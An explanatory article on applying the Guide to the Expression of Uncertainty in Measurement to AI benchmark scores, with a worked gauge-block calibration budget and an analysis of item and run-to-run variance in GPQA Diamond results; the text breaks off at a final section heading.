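# Uncertainty budgets for AI evaluation scores: applying the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement

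## How measurement science states uncertainty, and how AI systems are scored

An uncertainty budget is a table of the things that could have made a measurement come out differently. It lists the size of each one and gives a single figure for the remaining uncertainty in the result. Laboratories that measure lengths, voltages or concentrations draw up these tables according to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), an international guide maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Metrology is the science of measurement.

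AI evaluation also produces numbers, most often the percentage of test questions a model gets right. These scores depend on the choice of questions, the wording of the prompt, who or what marked the answers, and chance. Published scores usually have an error bar for one or two of these sources, or none. Evaluators could use the GUM's method to account for more of them, though it was developed mainly for physical quantities and some of its assumptions fit AI scores only loosely.

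### Where the GUM came from

Physics students have long learned to distinguish random error from systematic error. Random error scatters repeated readings, and averaging more readings reduces it. Systematic error shifts every reading the same way, so repetition neither reveals nor reduces it. Laboratories agreed on this distinction but not on how to report the two kinds of error. Colclough (1987), in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, reprinted a representative set of the orthodox rules, which were to state the random part as a statistical spread and the systematic part as a maximum limit, and generally not to combine them. Other laboratories did combine them, some by plain addition and some by adding squares. Muller (1978), in *Some second thoughts on error statements*, a report for the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), complained that standards bodies had issued conflicting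 advice and that the lack of uniformity constantly troubled anyone compiling data.

A voltmeter example in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current edition of the GUM, can show how much reporting habits differed. The average of repeated readings from a digital voltmeter is 0.928571 V, and the scatter of the readings gives that average a standard deviation of 12 microvolts (µV). The manufacturer's specification allows the instrument to be off by up to 15 µV either way. A laboratory following the orthodox rules would report two figures, 12 µV random and 15 µV systematic. A more cautious one might add them and report 27 µV. A third might report 12 µV and leave out the instrument's error. A reader who saw only the reported figures could not have known that all three laboratories had the same data.

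A deeper problem with the two labels was that they depend on what the observer is measuring. Bich (2021), in *Measurement uncertainty*, quotes Gauss on an instrument for measuring angles whose scale has uneven markings. An observer who measures one angle repeatedly uses the same bad marking every time, so the error is constant. If the observer measures many different angles instead, the marking changes each time, and the same flaw behaves like a random error.

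In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in the field, asked the BIPM to resolve this. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories and had 21 replies by early 1979. Almost all favoured a common procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be. In 1980 experts from eleven national laboratories met and wrote Recommendation INC-1, a five-point outline that the CIPM approved in 1981 and reaffirmed in 1986. According to NIST's *Uncertainty of Measurement Results*, the CIPM gave the job of writing a detailed guide to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) because ISO was closer to industry and commerce. *Measurement Uncertainties* (Collé and Karp, 1987) reports on the first drafting meeting, held in Paris in October 1986. The GUM was published in 1993 and reprinted in 1995. Bich, who convened the working group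 responsible for it, describes the 2008 edition as essentially the 1995 text with minor corrections. Since 2017 JCGM has used the name for a suite of documents, which its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) introduces. The 2008 text still supplies the ordinary method of calculation.

The arithmetic in INC-1 was old. Bich points out that the GUM's formula for combining uncertainty components is, apart from notation, one that Gauss published in the 1820s for random errors. Gauss left constant errors out of the formula and told observers to find and remove them. INC-1 included the uncertainty that remains after constant errors are removed, and expressed it as a standard deviation like any other component.

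### Error, uncertainty and the measurand

Error is the difference between a measured value and the true value, so nobody can calculate it exactly without already knowing the true value. But a laboratory can state its uncertainty. JCGM's 2008 text defines uncertainty as a figure for the spread of values one could reasonably assign to the measured quantity. JCGM's 2023 introduction describes it more plainly as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring.

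A result with a large uncertainty may still have a small error, because it may lie very close to the true value by luck. The opposite case, in which an unrecognized effect adds to the error but not to the stated uncertainty, is worse. For example, if benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data and the evaluator does not know it, the score is too high but its error bar is no wider.

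The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. Its definition must be precise enough to give it one value at the accuracy required. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is precise enough for measuring to the nearest millimetre, but measuring to the nearest micrometre also requires specifying the temperature and air pressure, because the bar's length changes with temperature. An incomplete definition is itself a source of uncertainty, and two laboratories can get different values for what looks like the same quantity because each has filled in the missing details differently.

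### From components to one figure

The GUM's method starts by expressing every component of uncertainty as a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty. There are two ways to evaluate a standard uncertainty.

Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations. For $n$ independent readings with standard deviation $s$, the standard uncertainty of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. In a JCGM example, twenty temperature readings average 100.14 °C with a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the average has a standard uncertainty of 1.49/√20, or 0.33 °C.

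Type B evaluation uses any other method of estimating uncertainty, such as drawing on earlier data, a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or expert judgement. The voltmeter's limit of 15 µV is an example. If we know only that the instrument's offset lies within ±15 µV, we can treat all values in that range as equally likely. A flat distribution of half-width $a$ has a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{3}$, which here is 8.7 µV.

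JCGM distinguishes Type A from Type B components by how they are evaluated, not by their nature. The labels therefore don't mean random and systematic, or good evidence and guesswork. Both types rest on probability distributions and are expressed as standard deviations. Type A is not always more trustworthy. A standard deviation from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24 percent, and one from five readings by about 36 percent, so a good specification sheet can be more reliable than a short series of repeated readings. Colclough objected that the distributions assumed for Type B components often have no objective basis, and that combining them could understate the largest conceivable error. This objection stems from a dispute, which metrologists have not settled, over whether probability means long-run frequency or degree of belief.

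Next comes a measurement model, an equation that gives the result $y$ in terms of all the inputs that matter:

$$y = f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

Each input has a sensitivity coefficient $c_i$, which is how much $y$ changes when that input changes by one unit. (Mathematically it is the partial derivative of $f$.) When someone calculates the power in a resistor from the voltage across it, for instance, a 1 percent change in the voltage moves the power by about 2 percent, so doubt about the voltage counts double in relative terms. If the inputs are independent of one another, the combined standard uncertainty is the root of the sum of the squares:

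$$u_c(y) = \sqrt{c_1^2\,u^2(x_1) + c_2^2\,u^2(x_2) + \cdots + c_n^2\,u^2(x_n)}$$

Inputs that vary together need extra terms, and a strongly curved $f$ needs a better approximation than this one. For the voltmeter, the model is the average reading plus an offset, so both coefficients equal 1 and the result is √(12² + 8.7²), or 15 µV, which matches the manufacturer's limit only by coincidence. Plain addition would have given 20.7 µV. Taking the root of the summed squares gives less because independent deviations are seldom all in the same direction.

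Many users want an interval rather than a standard deviation, so the laboratory multiplies $u_c$ by a coverage factor $k$ to get the expanded uncertainty, $U = k\,u_c$. Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, gives $k = 2$ as the value used in most engineering work. This produces an interval with roughly 95 percent coverage when the distribution is close to normal and the standard deviations are not based on too few observations. The laboratory must state $k$ so that a reader can divide $U$ by it to recover $u_c$ for further calculations.

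When a laboratory recognizes a significant systematic effect, it corrects the result and includes the uncertainty of the correction in the budget. For example, a voltmeter connected across a high-resistance resistor draws a little current, which lowers the voltage being measured. The laboratory can calculate the shortfall from the resistances of the voltmeter and the resistor and add it back. But it knows those resistances only approximately, so the correction has its own standard uncertainty. JCGM advises against leaving out a known correction and widening the interval to cover it. JCGM also warns against counting an effect twice, which happens when the effect already shows up in the scatter of the readings and the laboratory also enters it separately in the budget.

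### How an AI score arises

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items. The evaluator puts each item into a prompt, with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, and the model produces an answer. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same item can produce a different answer. For tasks that require action, such as repairing software, the model works inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, passes on its commands and stops it when time or money runs out. A grader then turns the output into a mark. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four grading methods: comparing the answer with a reference answer, reading the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, having another language model judge the answer (an AI grader), and executing the output to see whether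 it works. Finally, the evaluator averages the marks.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on 100 engineering tasks, illustrates that last step. Each model attempts each task five times, and each run gets a score between 0 and 1. The five scores are averaged for each task, and the task means are then averaged for the whole benchmark. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), an AI grader checks each of 615 answers against a list of criteria. The same marks are used to calculate scores for different measurands. One published score averages the share of criteria met, and another counts only the answers that met every criterion.

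The items raise the same problem of definition as the steel bar. A reader may want the model's benchmark accuracy, meaning its success rate on exactly these questions, but more often wants its generalized accuracy, meaning its success rate on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. The choice of items adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, because the items are part of its definition, but it may be the largest source of uncertainty in generalized accuracy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* therefore reports two intervals. One reflects how far the score might move on a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. The other reflects only the variation from run to run, and it rests on five values, so by JCGM's figures its width is a rough estimate. Entering both in a budget as separate lines would count the run-to-run noise twice, because each task score is a mean of five noisy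 runs and the scatter between tasks already includes that noise.

Most of the other parts of an evaluation correspond to sources in JCGM's list of common sources of uncertainty in physical measurements. The matches below are loose in places, especially for the harness.

| Part of the evaluation | How it could have gone otherwise | Nearest source in JCGM's list |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Another set of questions on the same subject | A sample that does not represent the measurand |
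| Prompt | Other wording, other examples, another answer format | Incomplete definition of the measurand |
| Model run | Another random draw under the same settings | Variation in repeated observations |
| Harness | Other tools, a longer time limit, more retries | Poorly known effects of the environment |
| Grader | A stricter grader, a corrected answer key | Personal bias in reading an instrument; inexact reference standards |
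| Average | Credit for part of an answer, or none | Assumptions built into the method |

Few evaluators have estimated the size of all six sources. The business benchmark calculates its error bars by resampling its questions, so they don't account for uncertainty in the AI grader's marks. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists three major sources: the sample of prompts, mistakes by the automatic evaluator, and variation in the model's responses. It reports that the evaluator's mistakes were the largest source its developers had observed.

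### A budget in percentage points

Suppose a model scores 72 percent on a benchmark. An earlier comparison with human markers found that the AI grader inflated scores by about 2 percentage points, with a standard uncertainty of 2 points, so the corrected score is 70 percent. The evaluator wants to estimate generalized accuracy, and puts the standard uncertainty from the choice of items at 4 points and, separately, that from run-to-run variation at 1 point. Every component is in percentage points of the final score, so the sensitivity coefficients are all 1 or −1 and have no effect once squared.

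| Component | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Type A | 4 | 16 | 76% |
| Correction for the grader | Type B | 2 | 4 | 19% |
| Run-to-run variation | Type A | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Combined | | 4.6 | 21 | 100% |

With $k = 2$, the evaluator would report 70 ± 9 percent. Because the components are squared before they are added, the largest one mostly determines the total. Running the model enough times to eliminate the run-to-run component would only reduce the combined uncertainty from 4.6 to 4.5, which hardly justifies the computing cost. Halving the item component, which takes about four times as many items, would reduce the combined uncertainty to 3.0 with the other components unchanged. An evaluator who included only the run-to-run component, which is the easiest to measure, would report ± 2 instead of ± 9.

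*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of 37 detective-style reasoning questions, gives a standard deviation of 0.08 for the variation between runs, on its own scoring scale, and 0.17 for a single-run score once the small sample of questions is included. If the two sources are independent, the questions alone account for about 0.15, so averaging over unlimited runs would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.17 to about 0.15. Expressing a model's score as a percentile of human performance changed the measurand and added a third source of uncertainty, because only five people had been tested. This source mattered about as much as the sample of questions. The developers' best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile, but with all three sources included, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that it was at the 86th or above.

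### Earlier proposals for a metrology of AI

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued in *Metrology for AI* that a benchmark is a measuring instrument, and that anyone reporting a reading should also state how fine a difference the instrument can detect. They tested this on WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity. Researchers scored a system by how closely its ranking of the pairs matched the ranking by average human rating, and four published systems had scored from 0.739 to 0.841. When Welty and colleagues compared each system with the raters one at a time, the match varied so much from rater to rater that no pair of systems differed significantly. They concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four systems, despite the apparent steady progress in their scores.

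That conclusion is probably too strong. The published test statistics fit a calculation that treats each system's raters as a separate group, when they were the same people. A rater with unusual opinions will tend to match all four systems badly, and comparing the systems rater by rater would cancel much of that effect. The other experiment, which collected new ratings from different groups of people, is harder to dispute. The systems kept their order, but the scores fell so far that the weakest system scored higher on the original ratings than the best system did on one of the new sets. The value of a score therefore depended on who the raters were, which matters to anyone who wants to quote the score by itself.

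Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, called for "model metrology" as a separate discipline. They argued that the people who build AI models still build most of the tests, whereas astronomers, who once built their own telescopes, later left that work to specialists. They want tests that are confined to a concrete task, newly generated so that models cannot memorize them, and easy for customers to run with their own rules. One of their examples is Air Canada, which a court held liable for a discount that its chatbot had invented, a failure that no general benchmark score would have predicted. Their argument is mostly about whether a test measures the right thing. An uncertainty budget does not answer that, because a score can have a small, correctly stated uncertainty and still measure the wrong task.

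Metrologists have instead treated the AI system itself as the instrument. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, address a gap in the GUM, which deals with quantities. A classifier outputs a category, such as a type of land cover in a satellite image, and categories have no average or standard deviation. Bilson and colleagues propose giving a probability for every possible category and deriving the uncertainty from those probabilities. They trace the uncertainty to five sources: the training data, inputs that do not determine the correct category, the choice of model, the model's fitted parameters, and the new data the classifier receives. Two of their case studies concern satellite images and heart rhythm. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) likewise treats a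 medical AI system as an instrument that needs calibration before anyone relies on it.

Those proposals concern uncertainty about a single output, such as one diagnosis, whereas a benchmark score summarises many. Each output may be marked only pass or fail, but the share of passes is a number with a mean and a standard deviation, so the GUM's formulas apply to it unchanged. It is less clear whether the score counts as a measurement in JCGM's sense. The 2008 text mainly covers well-defined physical quantities. JCGM's 2023 introduction also admits computational processes and properties of virtual objects, but it still requires comparison with a measurement standard at some point, and AI evaluation has no agreed standard equivalent to the metre or the volt.

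## A complete uncertainty budget: calibrating a gauge block

A gauge block is a small block, usually of steel, with two flat, parallel end faces a precisely known distance apart. Machine shops use these blocks to set and check their measuring tools. Calibrating a block means measuring its length and stating the uncertainty. JCGM's first example in the annexes to the GUM is the calibration of a 50 mm block. It needs several things that the voltmeter example did not, including a way to handle inputs that vary together. JCGM simplified the case and warns that its numbers need not describe a real measurement. JCGM also included gauge block calibration in the 2024 draft of a collection of examples that came out in July 2026.

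### The measurement equation

The measurand is the block's length $l$ at 20 °C. The laboratory determines it by comparing the block with a standard, another block of the same nominal length whose certificate gives its length $l_S$ at 20 °C. An instrument called a comparator measures the small difference $d$ in length between the two blocks.

Neither block is at exactly 20 °C during the comparison, so each is slightly longer or shorter than its length at that temperature. Let $\alpha$ be the block's coefficient of thermal expansion (the fraction by which it lengthens per degree) and $\theta$ its deviation from 20 °C, with $\alpha_S$ and $\theta_S$ for the standard. Then

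$$d = l(1+\alpha\theta) - l_S(1+\alpha_S\theta_S)$$

Solving for $l$ and dropping terms too small to matter gives

$$l = l_S + d + l_S(\alpha_S\theta_S - \alpha\theta)$$

The two temperatures are not independent, because both blocks lie on the same test bed. Nor are the two expansion coefficients, because the blocks are of similar material. JCGM therefore rewrites the equation using the differences $\delta\theta = \theta - \theta_S$ and $\delta\alpha = \alpha - \alpha_S$:

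$$l = l_S + d - l_S(\delta\alpha\,\theta + \alpha_S\,\delta\theta)$$

The best estimate of both differences is zero, so the temperature term does not change the estimated length. It does add a good deal to the uncertainty. The certificate gives 50.000623 mm for the standard, and five comparisons average 215 nanometres (nm), so the block's estimated length is 50.000838 mm.

### A standard uncertainty for each input

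The standard's certificate gives an expanded uncertainty of 75 nm with a coverage factor of 3. Dividing 75 nm by 3 gives a standard uncertainty of 25 nm. This is a Type B evaluation for the laboratory doing the calibration, even if the certificate's issuer based the figure partly on repeated readings.

For the measured difference, the laboratory uses a standard deviation of 13 nm from 25 earlier comparisons between two standard blocks, because its own five readings are too few to give a good estimate. The average of the five readings then has a standard uncertainty of 13/√5, or 5.8 nm. This is a Type A evaluation, and it relies on the comparator still performing as it did in the earlier comparisons.

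The comparator's certificate gives two Type B components. The first is ±10 nm for random errors, at a 95 percent level of confidence, based on six readings. JCGM divides this by 2.57, from Student's t-distribution, instead of the normal distribution's 1.96, because six readings leave the standard deviation poorly known and the t-distribution's wider tails allow for that. The result is 3.9 nm. The second is 20 nm for systematic errors at the "three sigma level", so one standard deviation is 6.7 nm. Combined with the 5.8 nm from the readings, these components give 9.7 nm for $d$. JCGM does not explain why the scatter of the readings would not already include the comparator's random errors. If it does, the budget counts them twice, but removing the 3.9 nm would lower the final figure by less than half a nanometre.

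The inputs for temperature and expansion are all Type B. The laboratory believes that the two blocks differ in temperature by no more than 0.05 °C and knows nothing else about the difference, so it assumes the same flat distribution as for the voltmeter's offset, which metrologists call rectangular. With limits $\pm a$, its variance is the average of $x^2$ between them:

$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a} x^2\,dx = \frac{a^2}{3}$$

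The standard uncertainty is therefore $a/\sqrt{3}$, here 0.029 °C. By the same rule, the difference in expansion coefficients, with limits of ±1 × 10⁻⁶ per °C, has a standard uncertainty of 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per °C. The standard's own coefficient is 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ per °C, with limits of ±2 × 10⁻⁶ per °C, so its standard uncertainty is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per °C.

The test bed has an average temperature of 19.9 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 °C. Its thermostat also makes the temperature rise and fall by 0.5 °C around the average, and nobody recorded the temperature at each reading. A temperature that follows a sine wave spends more time near its extremes than near the middle, so its distribution is U-shaped (an arcsine distribution). For a wave of amplitude $a$, the standard deviation is $a/\sqrt{2}$ because the square of a sine wave averages one half. The cycle therefore contributes 0.35 °C, and the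 two components combine to 0.41 °C.

JCGM gives conversions for other kinds of information too:

| What the laboratory knows | Assumed distribution | Standard uncertainty | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded uncertainty $U$ and its factor $k$ | None needed | $U/k$ | Length of the standard |
| 95 percent limits $\pm a$, ample data | Normal | $a/1.96$ | None |
| 95 percent limits $\pm a$, few readings | Student's t | $a/t$ | Comparator's random errors |
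| Firm limits $\pm a$, nothing else | Rectangular | $a/\sqrt{3}$ | Differences in temperature and expansion |
| Firm limits $\pm a$, middle more likely | Triangular | $a/\sqrt{6}$ | None |
| Smooth cycle between $\pm a$ | Arcsine | $a/\sqrt{2}$ | Thermostat cycle |
| Even chance of lying within $\pm a$ | Normal | $1.48a$ | None |

Choosing among these distributions takes judgement. If the laboratory had reason to think the blocks were probably close to the same temperature, it could use a triangular distribution for their temperature difference, which would reduce the combined uncertainty from 32 to 29 nm. JCGM advises gathering more data when a component based only on limits contributes significantly to the combined uncertainty.

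### Sensitivity coefficients and the budget table

Differentiating the measurement equation at the best estimates gives the sensitivity coefficients. For $l_S$ and $d$ the coefficient is 1. For the temperature difference it is $-l_S\alpha_S$, or −575 nm per °C, which is how much the length of a 50 mm block of this material changes with each degree. For the difference in expansion coefficients it is $-l_S\theta$, which is small because the bed is only 0.1 °C from 20 °C. The coefficients for the bed temperature, $-l_S\,\delta\alpha$, and the standard's expansion coefficient, $-l_S\,\delta\theta$, are both zero because the best estimates of $\delta\alpha$ and $\delta\theta$ are zero.

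Multiplying each standard uncertainty by the size of its coefficient converts it into nanometres of length:

| Input | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (nm) | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the standard, $l_S$ | Type B | 25 nm | 1 | 25 | 18 |
| Measured difference, $d$ | Types A and B | 9.7 nm | 1 | 9.7 | 25.6 |
| Temperature difference, $\delta\theta$ | Type B | 0.029 °C | −575 nm/°C | 16.6 | 2 |
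| Difference in expansion, $\delta\alpha$ | Type B | 0.58 × 10⁻⁶/°C | 5 nm per 10⁻⁶/°C | 2.9 | 50 |
| Bed temperature, $\theta$ | Type B | 0.41 °C | 0 | 0 | |
| Expansion of the standard, $\alpha_S$ | Type B | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶/°C | 0 | 0 | |
| Combined | | | | 32 | 16 |

The square root of the sum of the squared contributions is $\sqrt{25^2 + 9.7^2 + 16.6^2 + 2.9^2}$, or 32 nm. A laboratory that considered only the scatter of its readings would report an uncertainty of 5.8 nm, less than a fifth of that. Unlimited readings would lower the total by only about half a nanometre.

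The standard's certificate accounts for 62 percent of the variance, so a better standard would help most. Japan's national metrology institute calibrates steel blocks with an interferometer, which measures length in wavelengths of light. AIST's *Gauge Blocks (Simplified)* lists expanded uncertainties, with $k = 2$, of 14 nm for a 10 mm block and 27 nm for a 100 mm block. The larger figure corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 13.5 nm. Even that value for the 50 mm standard would reduce the total to 24 nm, and the temperature difference would then be the largest component.

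### Degrees of freedom and the expanded uncertainty

JCGM's example uses an interval with about 99 percent coverage. The coverage factor would be 2.58 if the distribution were normal and the combined standard uncertainty were known exactly. But several components are rough estimates, so the factor has to be larger.

The last column of the table shows how rough the standard uncertainties are, expressed as degrees of freedom. A standard deviation calculated from $n$ readings has $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, so the 25 earlier comparisons give 24. A Type B component has no readings to count, so JCGM assigns it $1/(2r^2)$ degrees of freedom, where $r$ is the fraction by which the standard uncertainty itself might be wrong. A figure reliable to 10 percent gets 50, one reliable to 25 percent gets 8, and one reliable to 50 percent, such as the limits on the temperature difference, gets only 2.

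The Welch–Satterthwaite formula combines these into effective degrees of freedom for the total. With $u_i$ as the contribution of input $i$ and $\nu_i$ as its degrees of freedom,

$$\nu_\text{eff} = \frac{u_c^4}{\sum_i u_i^4/\nu_i} = \frac{1002^2}{\dfrac{25^4}{18} + \dfrac{9.7^4}{25.6} + \dfrac{2.9^4}{50} + \dfrac{16.6^4}{2}} = 16.7$$

where 1002 nm² is the combined variance. JCGM rounds down to 16. The t-distribution with 16 degrees of freedom gives a 99 percent factor of 2.92, so the expanded uncertainty is 2.92 × 32, or 93 nm, and the laboratory reports the length as 50.000838 ± 0.000093 mm.

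The temperature difference contributes about a quarter of the variance but nearly two-thirds of the denominator in that formula, because the laboratory has so little confidence in its limits. If the laboratory knew those limits exactly, the coverage factor would fall to 2.69 and the expanded uncertainty to 86 nm, while the standard uncertainty would stay at 32 nm. But the degrees of freedom for a Type B component are themselves a judgement of how reliable another judgement is, and JCGM describes the whole procedure as an approximation.

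### Inputs that vary together

For inputs that are not independent, the general law of propagation of uncertainty adds a covariance term for every pair. With $g_i$ as the sensitivity coefficient of input $i$ multiplied by its standard uncertainty,

$$u_c^2 = \sum_i g_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}\,g_i\,g_j$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation coefficient of inputs $i$ and $j$, which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero for independent inputs. A covariance term can raise or lower the total, depending on the signs of the correlation and the two sensitivity coefficients.

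In the gauge block example, accounting for correlation would greatly lower the total uncertainty. Suppose the laboratory had kept the two block temperatures as separate inputs, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.41 °C. Treating them as independent would give a temperature component of about 330 nm, ten times the correct total. But a warm bed lengthens both blocks almost equally, so most of the effect cancels in the comparison. A correlation coefficient of 0.9975 would reproduce the budget's component of about 17 nm. A laboratory that guessed 0.99 would get 33 nm, and few laboratories could defend choosing one value over the other. Setting limits on the temperature difference directly is far easier, so JCGM rewrote the equation to use that difference. JCGM generally advises avoiding correlations by making the shared influence a separate input.

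Correlation can also make the combined uncertainty much larger. JCGM describes ten resistors of 1,000 ohms, all calibrated against one standard resistor with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. If someone connects them in series, an error in the standard shifts all ten values the same way, so the combined uncertainty is ten times 0.1 ohm, or 1 ohm. The formula for independent inputs would give 0.32 ohm. An AI grader that is too lenient on every answer has a similar effect on a benchmark score.

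When a laboratory reads two inputs at the same time, it can estimate their correlation from the data. In another JCGM example, the quantity of interest is voltage divided by current, and five simultaneous readings of the two have a correlation of −0.36. A high voltage tends to occur with a low current, and both raise the ratio, so the correlation increases its standard uncertainty from about 0.20 to 0.24 ohm.

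### The second-order term

The zeros in the budget table are misleading. The bed temperature has a zero coefficient because the best estimate is that the two blocks expand equally, in which case their shared temperature makes no difference. But the blocks may expand unequally, and then the temperature affects the result. The coefficient does not reflect this because it is a derivative, which describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay at their best estimates.

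The equation contains the product $\delta\alpha\,\theta$. For two independent quantities $X$ and $Y$ with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the variance of the product is

$$\mu_X^2\sigma_Y^2 + \mu_Y^2\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_X^2\sigma_Y^2$$

The ordinary propagation formula includes only the first two terms. Because the mean of $\delta\alpha$ is zero, one of them vanishes and the other is the 2.9 nm in the table. The omitted term is $l_S\,u(\delta\alpha)\,u(\theta)$, or 11.7 nm, which is four times as large. The product $\alpha_S\,\delta\theta$ has a similar omitted term of 1.7 nm. Including both raises the combined standard uncertainty from 32 to 34 nm.

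JCGM (2008), a supplement to the GUM, repeated the calculation by Monte Carlo simulation and obtained a larger standard uncertainty, 36 nm, partly because the simulation used wider distributions for poorly known inputs. The 99 percent interval was only 1 nm longer, because the original calculation had used too small a standard uncertainty and too large a coverage factor, and the two errors almost cancelled.

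In other nonlinear models, second-order terms can shift the estimate as well as widen its uncertainty. The minutes of JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025) report that the GUM's main text handles this incorrectly, a previously unnoticed inconsistency. According to the minutes, the practical effect should be small because routine calibrations seldom use these terms. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) reports that an amendment began its final circulation in December 2025. Second-order terms do not shift the gauge block estimate, because $\delta\alpha$ averages zero and is independent of the bed temperature, so their product also averages zero.

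### What made this budget possible

The laboratory started with an equation that anyone in the field would accept, because it follows from the definition of thermal expansion. The laboratory calculated every sensitivity coefficient from this equation, without an experiment. It also had a traceable standard, meaning one whose value links back to the definition of the metre through a chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty. The laboratory knew enough physics to put limits on each remaining input, such as how much the thermal expansion of two similar pieces of steel can differ.

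AI evaluators have no comparable equation for how changing the prompt or harness affects a score. In that situation, the GUM allows a laboratory to find a sensitivity coefficient by experiment, changing one input while holding the others constant. JCGM adds that someone who could vary every input that affects a result could evaluate the uncertainty by statistics alone, but that laboratories rarely have the time or resources. AI evaluators can vary inputs more easily, since they can rerun a model with new questions, prompts or graders for little more than the cost of computing and grading.

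## GPQA Diamond: uncertainty from the choice of questions and from repeated answers

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. PhD-level experts wrote the questions, and the developers kept only those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model a score of 91.4 ± 2.0 percent on GPQA Diamond.

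The ± 2.0 includes uncertainty from the choice of questions and from chance variation in the answers. Whether it should include both depends on the measurand.

### One score, two measurands

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey, et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) formally defines the two measurands that a benchmark percentage can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the exact items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy across all similar items. If CAISI put the same 198 questions to GLM-5.2 a thousand times and averaged the results, it would know the model's benchmark accuracy almost exactly. It would still be unsure of the generalized accuracy, because another 198 equally suitable questions might be easier or harder.

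Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond, on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of tasks on which earlier language models did poorly) and on Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the resulting 95 percent intervals for GPQA Diamond. The choice of measurand hardly changes the estimated scores, but it does change the widths of the intervals. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but one that is much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy, which concerns only these 198 questions, but not in generalized accuracy, which extends to similar new questions.

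People usually report a score because they expect it to generalize, according to *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab. Exceptions mentioned in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) include a driving test with a published list of questions and important unsolved problems, where the goal is to succeed on those exact problems.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a model answers item $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and that its attempts are independent. An answer scores 1 or 0, so its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Write $\sigma_w^2$ for the average of this quantity over the items. It is the within-item variance component, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. With $n$ items and $r$ runs of each, the score averages $nr$ answers, and if the items are fixed its variance is

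$$u^2(\text{benchmark accuracy}) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nr}$$

For generalized accuracy, the items are a sample, and the probabilities $p_i$ differ from item to item. Write $\sigma_b^2$ for their variance, the between-item component. Averaging over $n$ items divides it by $n$, but repeating the same items does nothing to it. Luck in answering averages to zero on every item, whatever its difficulty, so the two variances simply add:

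$$u^2(\text{generalized accuracy}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nr}$$

More runs per question reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out this decomposition for AI evaluators, although statisticians had used it for decades.

With right-or-wrong scoring and a single run, nobody needs to know the split. If $\mu$ is the generalized accuracy, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ equals $\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma_b^2$, so the two components always sum to $\mu(1-\mu)$. For GLM-5.2 this gives

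$$u = \sqrt{\frac{0.914 \times 0.086}{198}} = 0.020$$

or 2.0 percentage points, the value that CAISI printed. The same formula reproduces the uncertainties of the other four models in CAISI's GPQA Diamond results, such as 95.5 ± 1.5 percent for GPT-5.5. All five scores also correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 198 (181 for GLM-5.2), so CAISI probably ran each question once per model.

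The formula applies to generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy because it treats lasting differences in difficulty between questions as chance variation. A chart caption in the assessment describes the error bars as standard errors, so the 2.0 is a standard uncertainty, and an expanded uncertainty with $k = 2$ would be ± 4.0 points. Such symmetric intervals become unreliable for scores near 100 percent and on small benchmarks, a problem that *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines.

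### What more runs can buy

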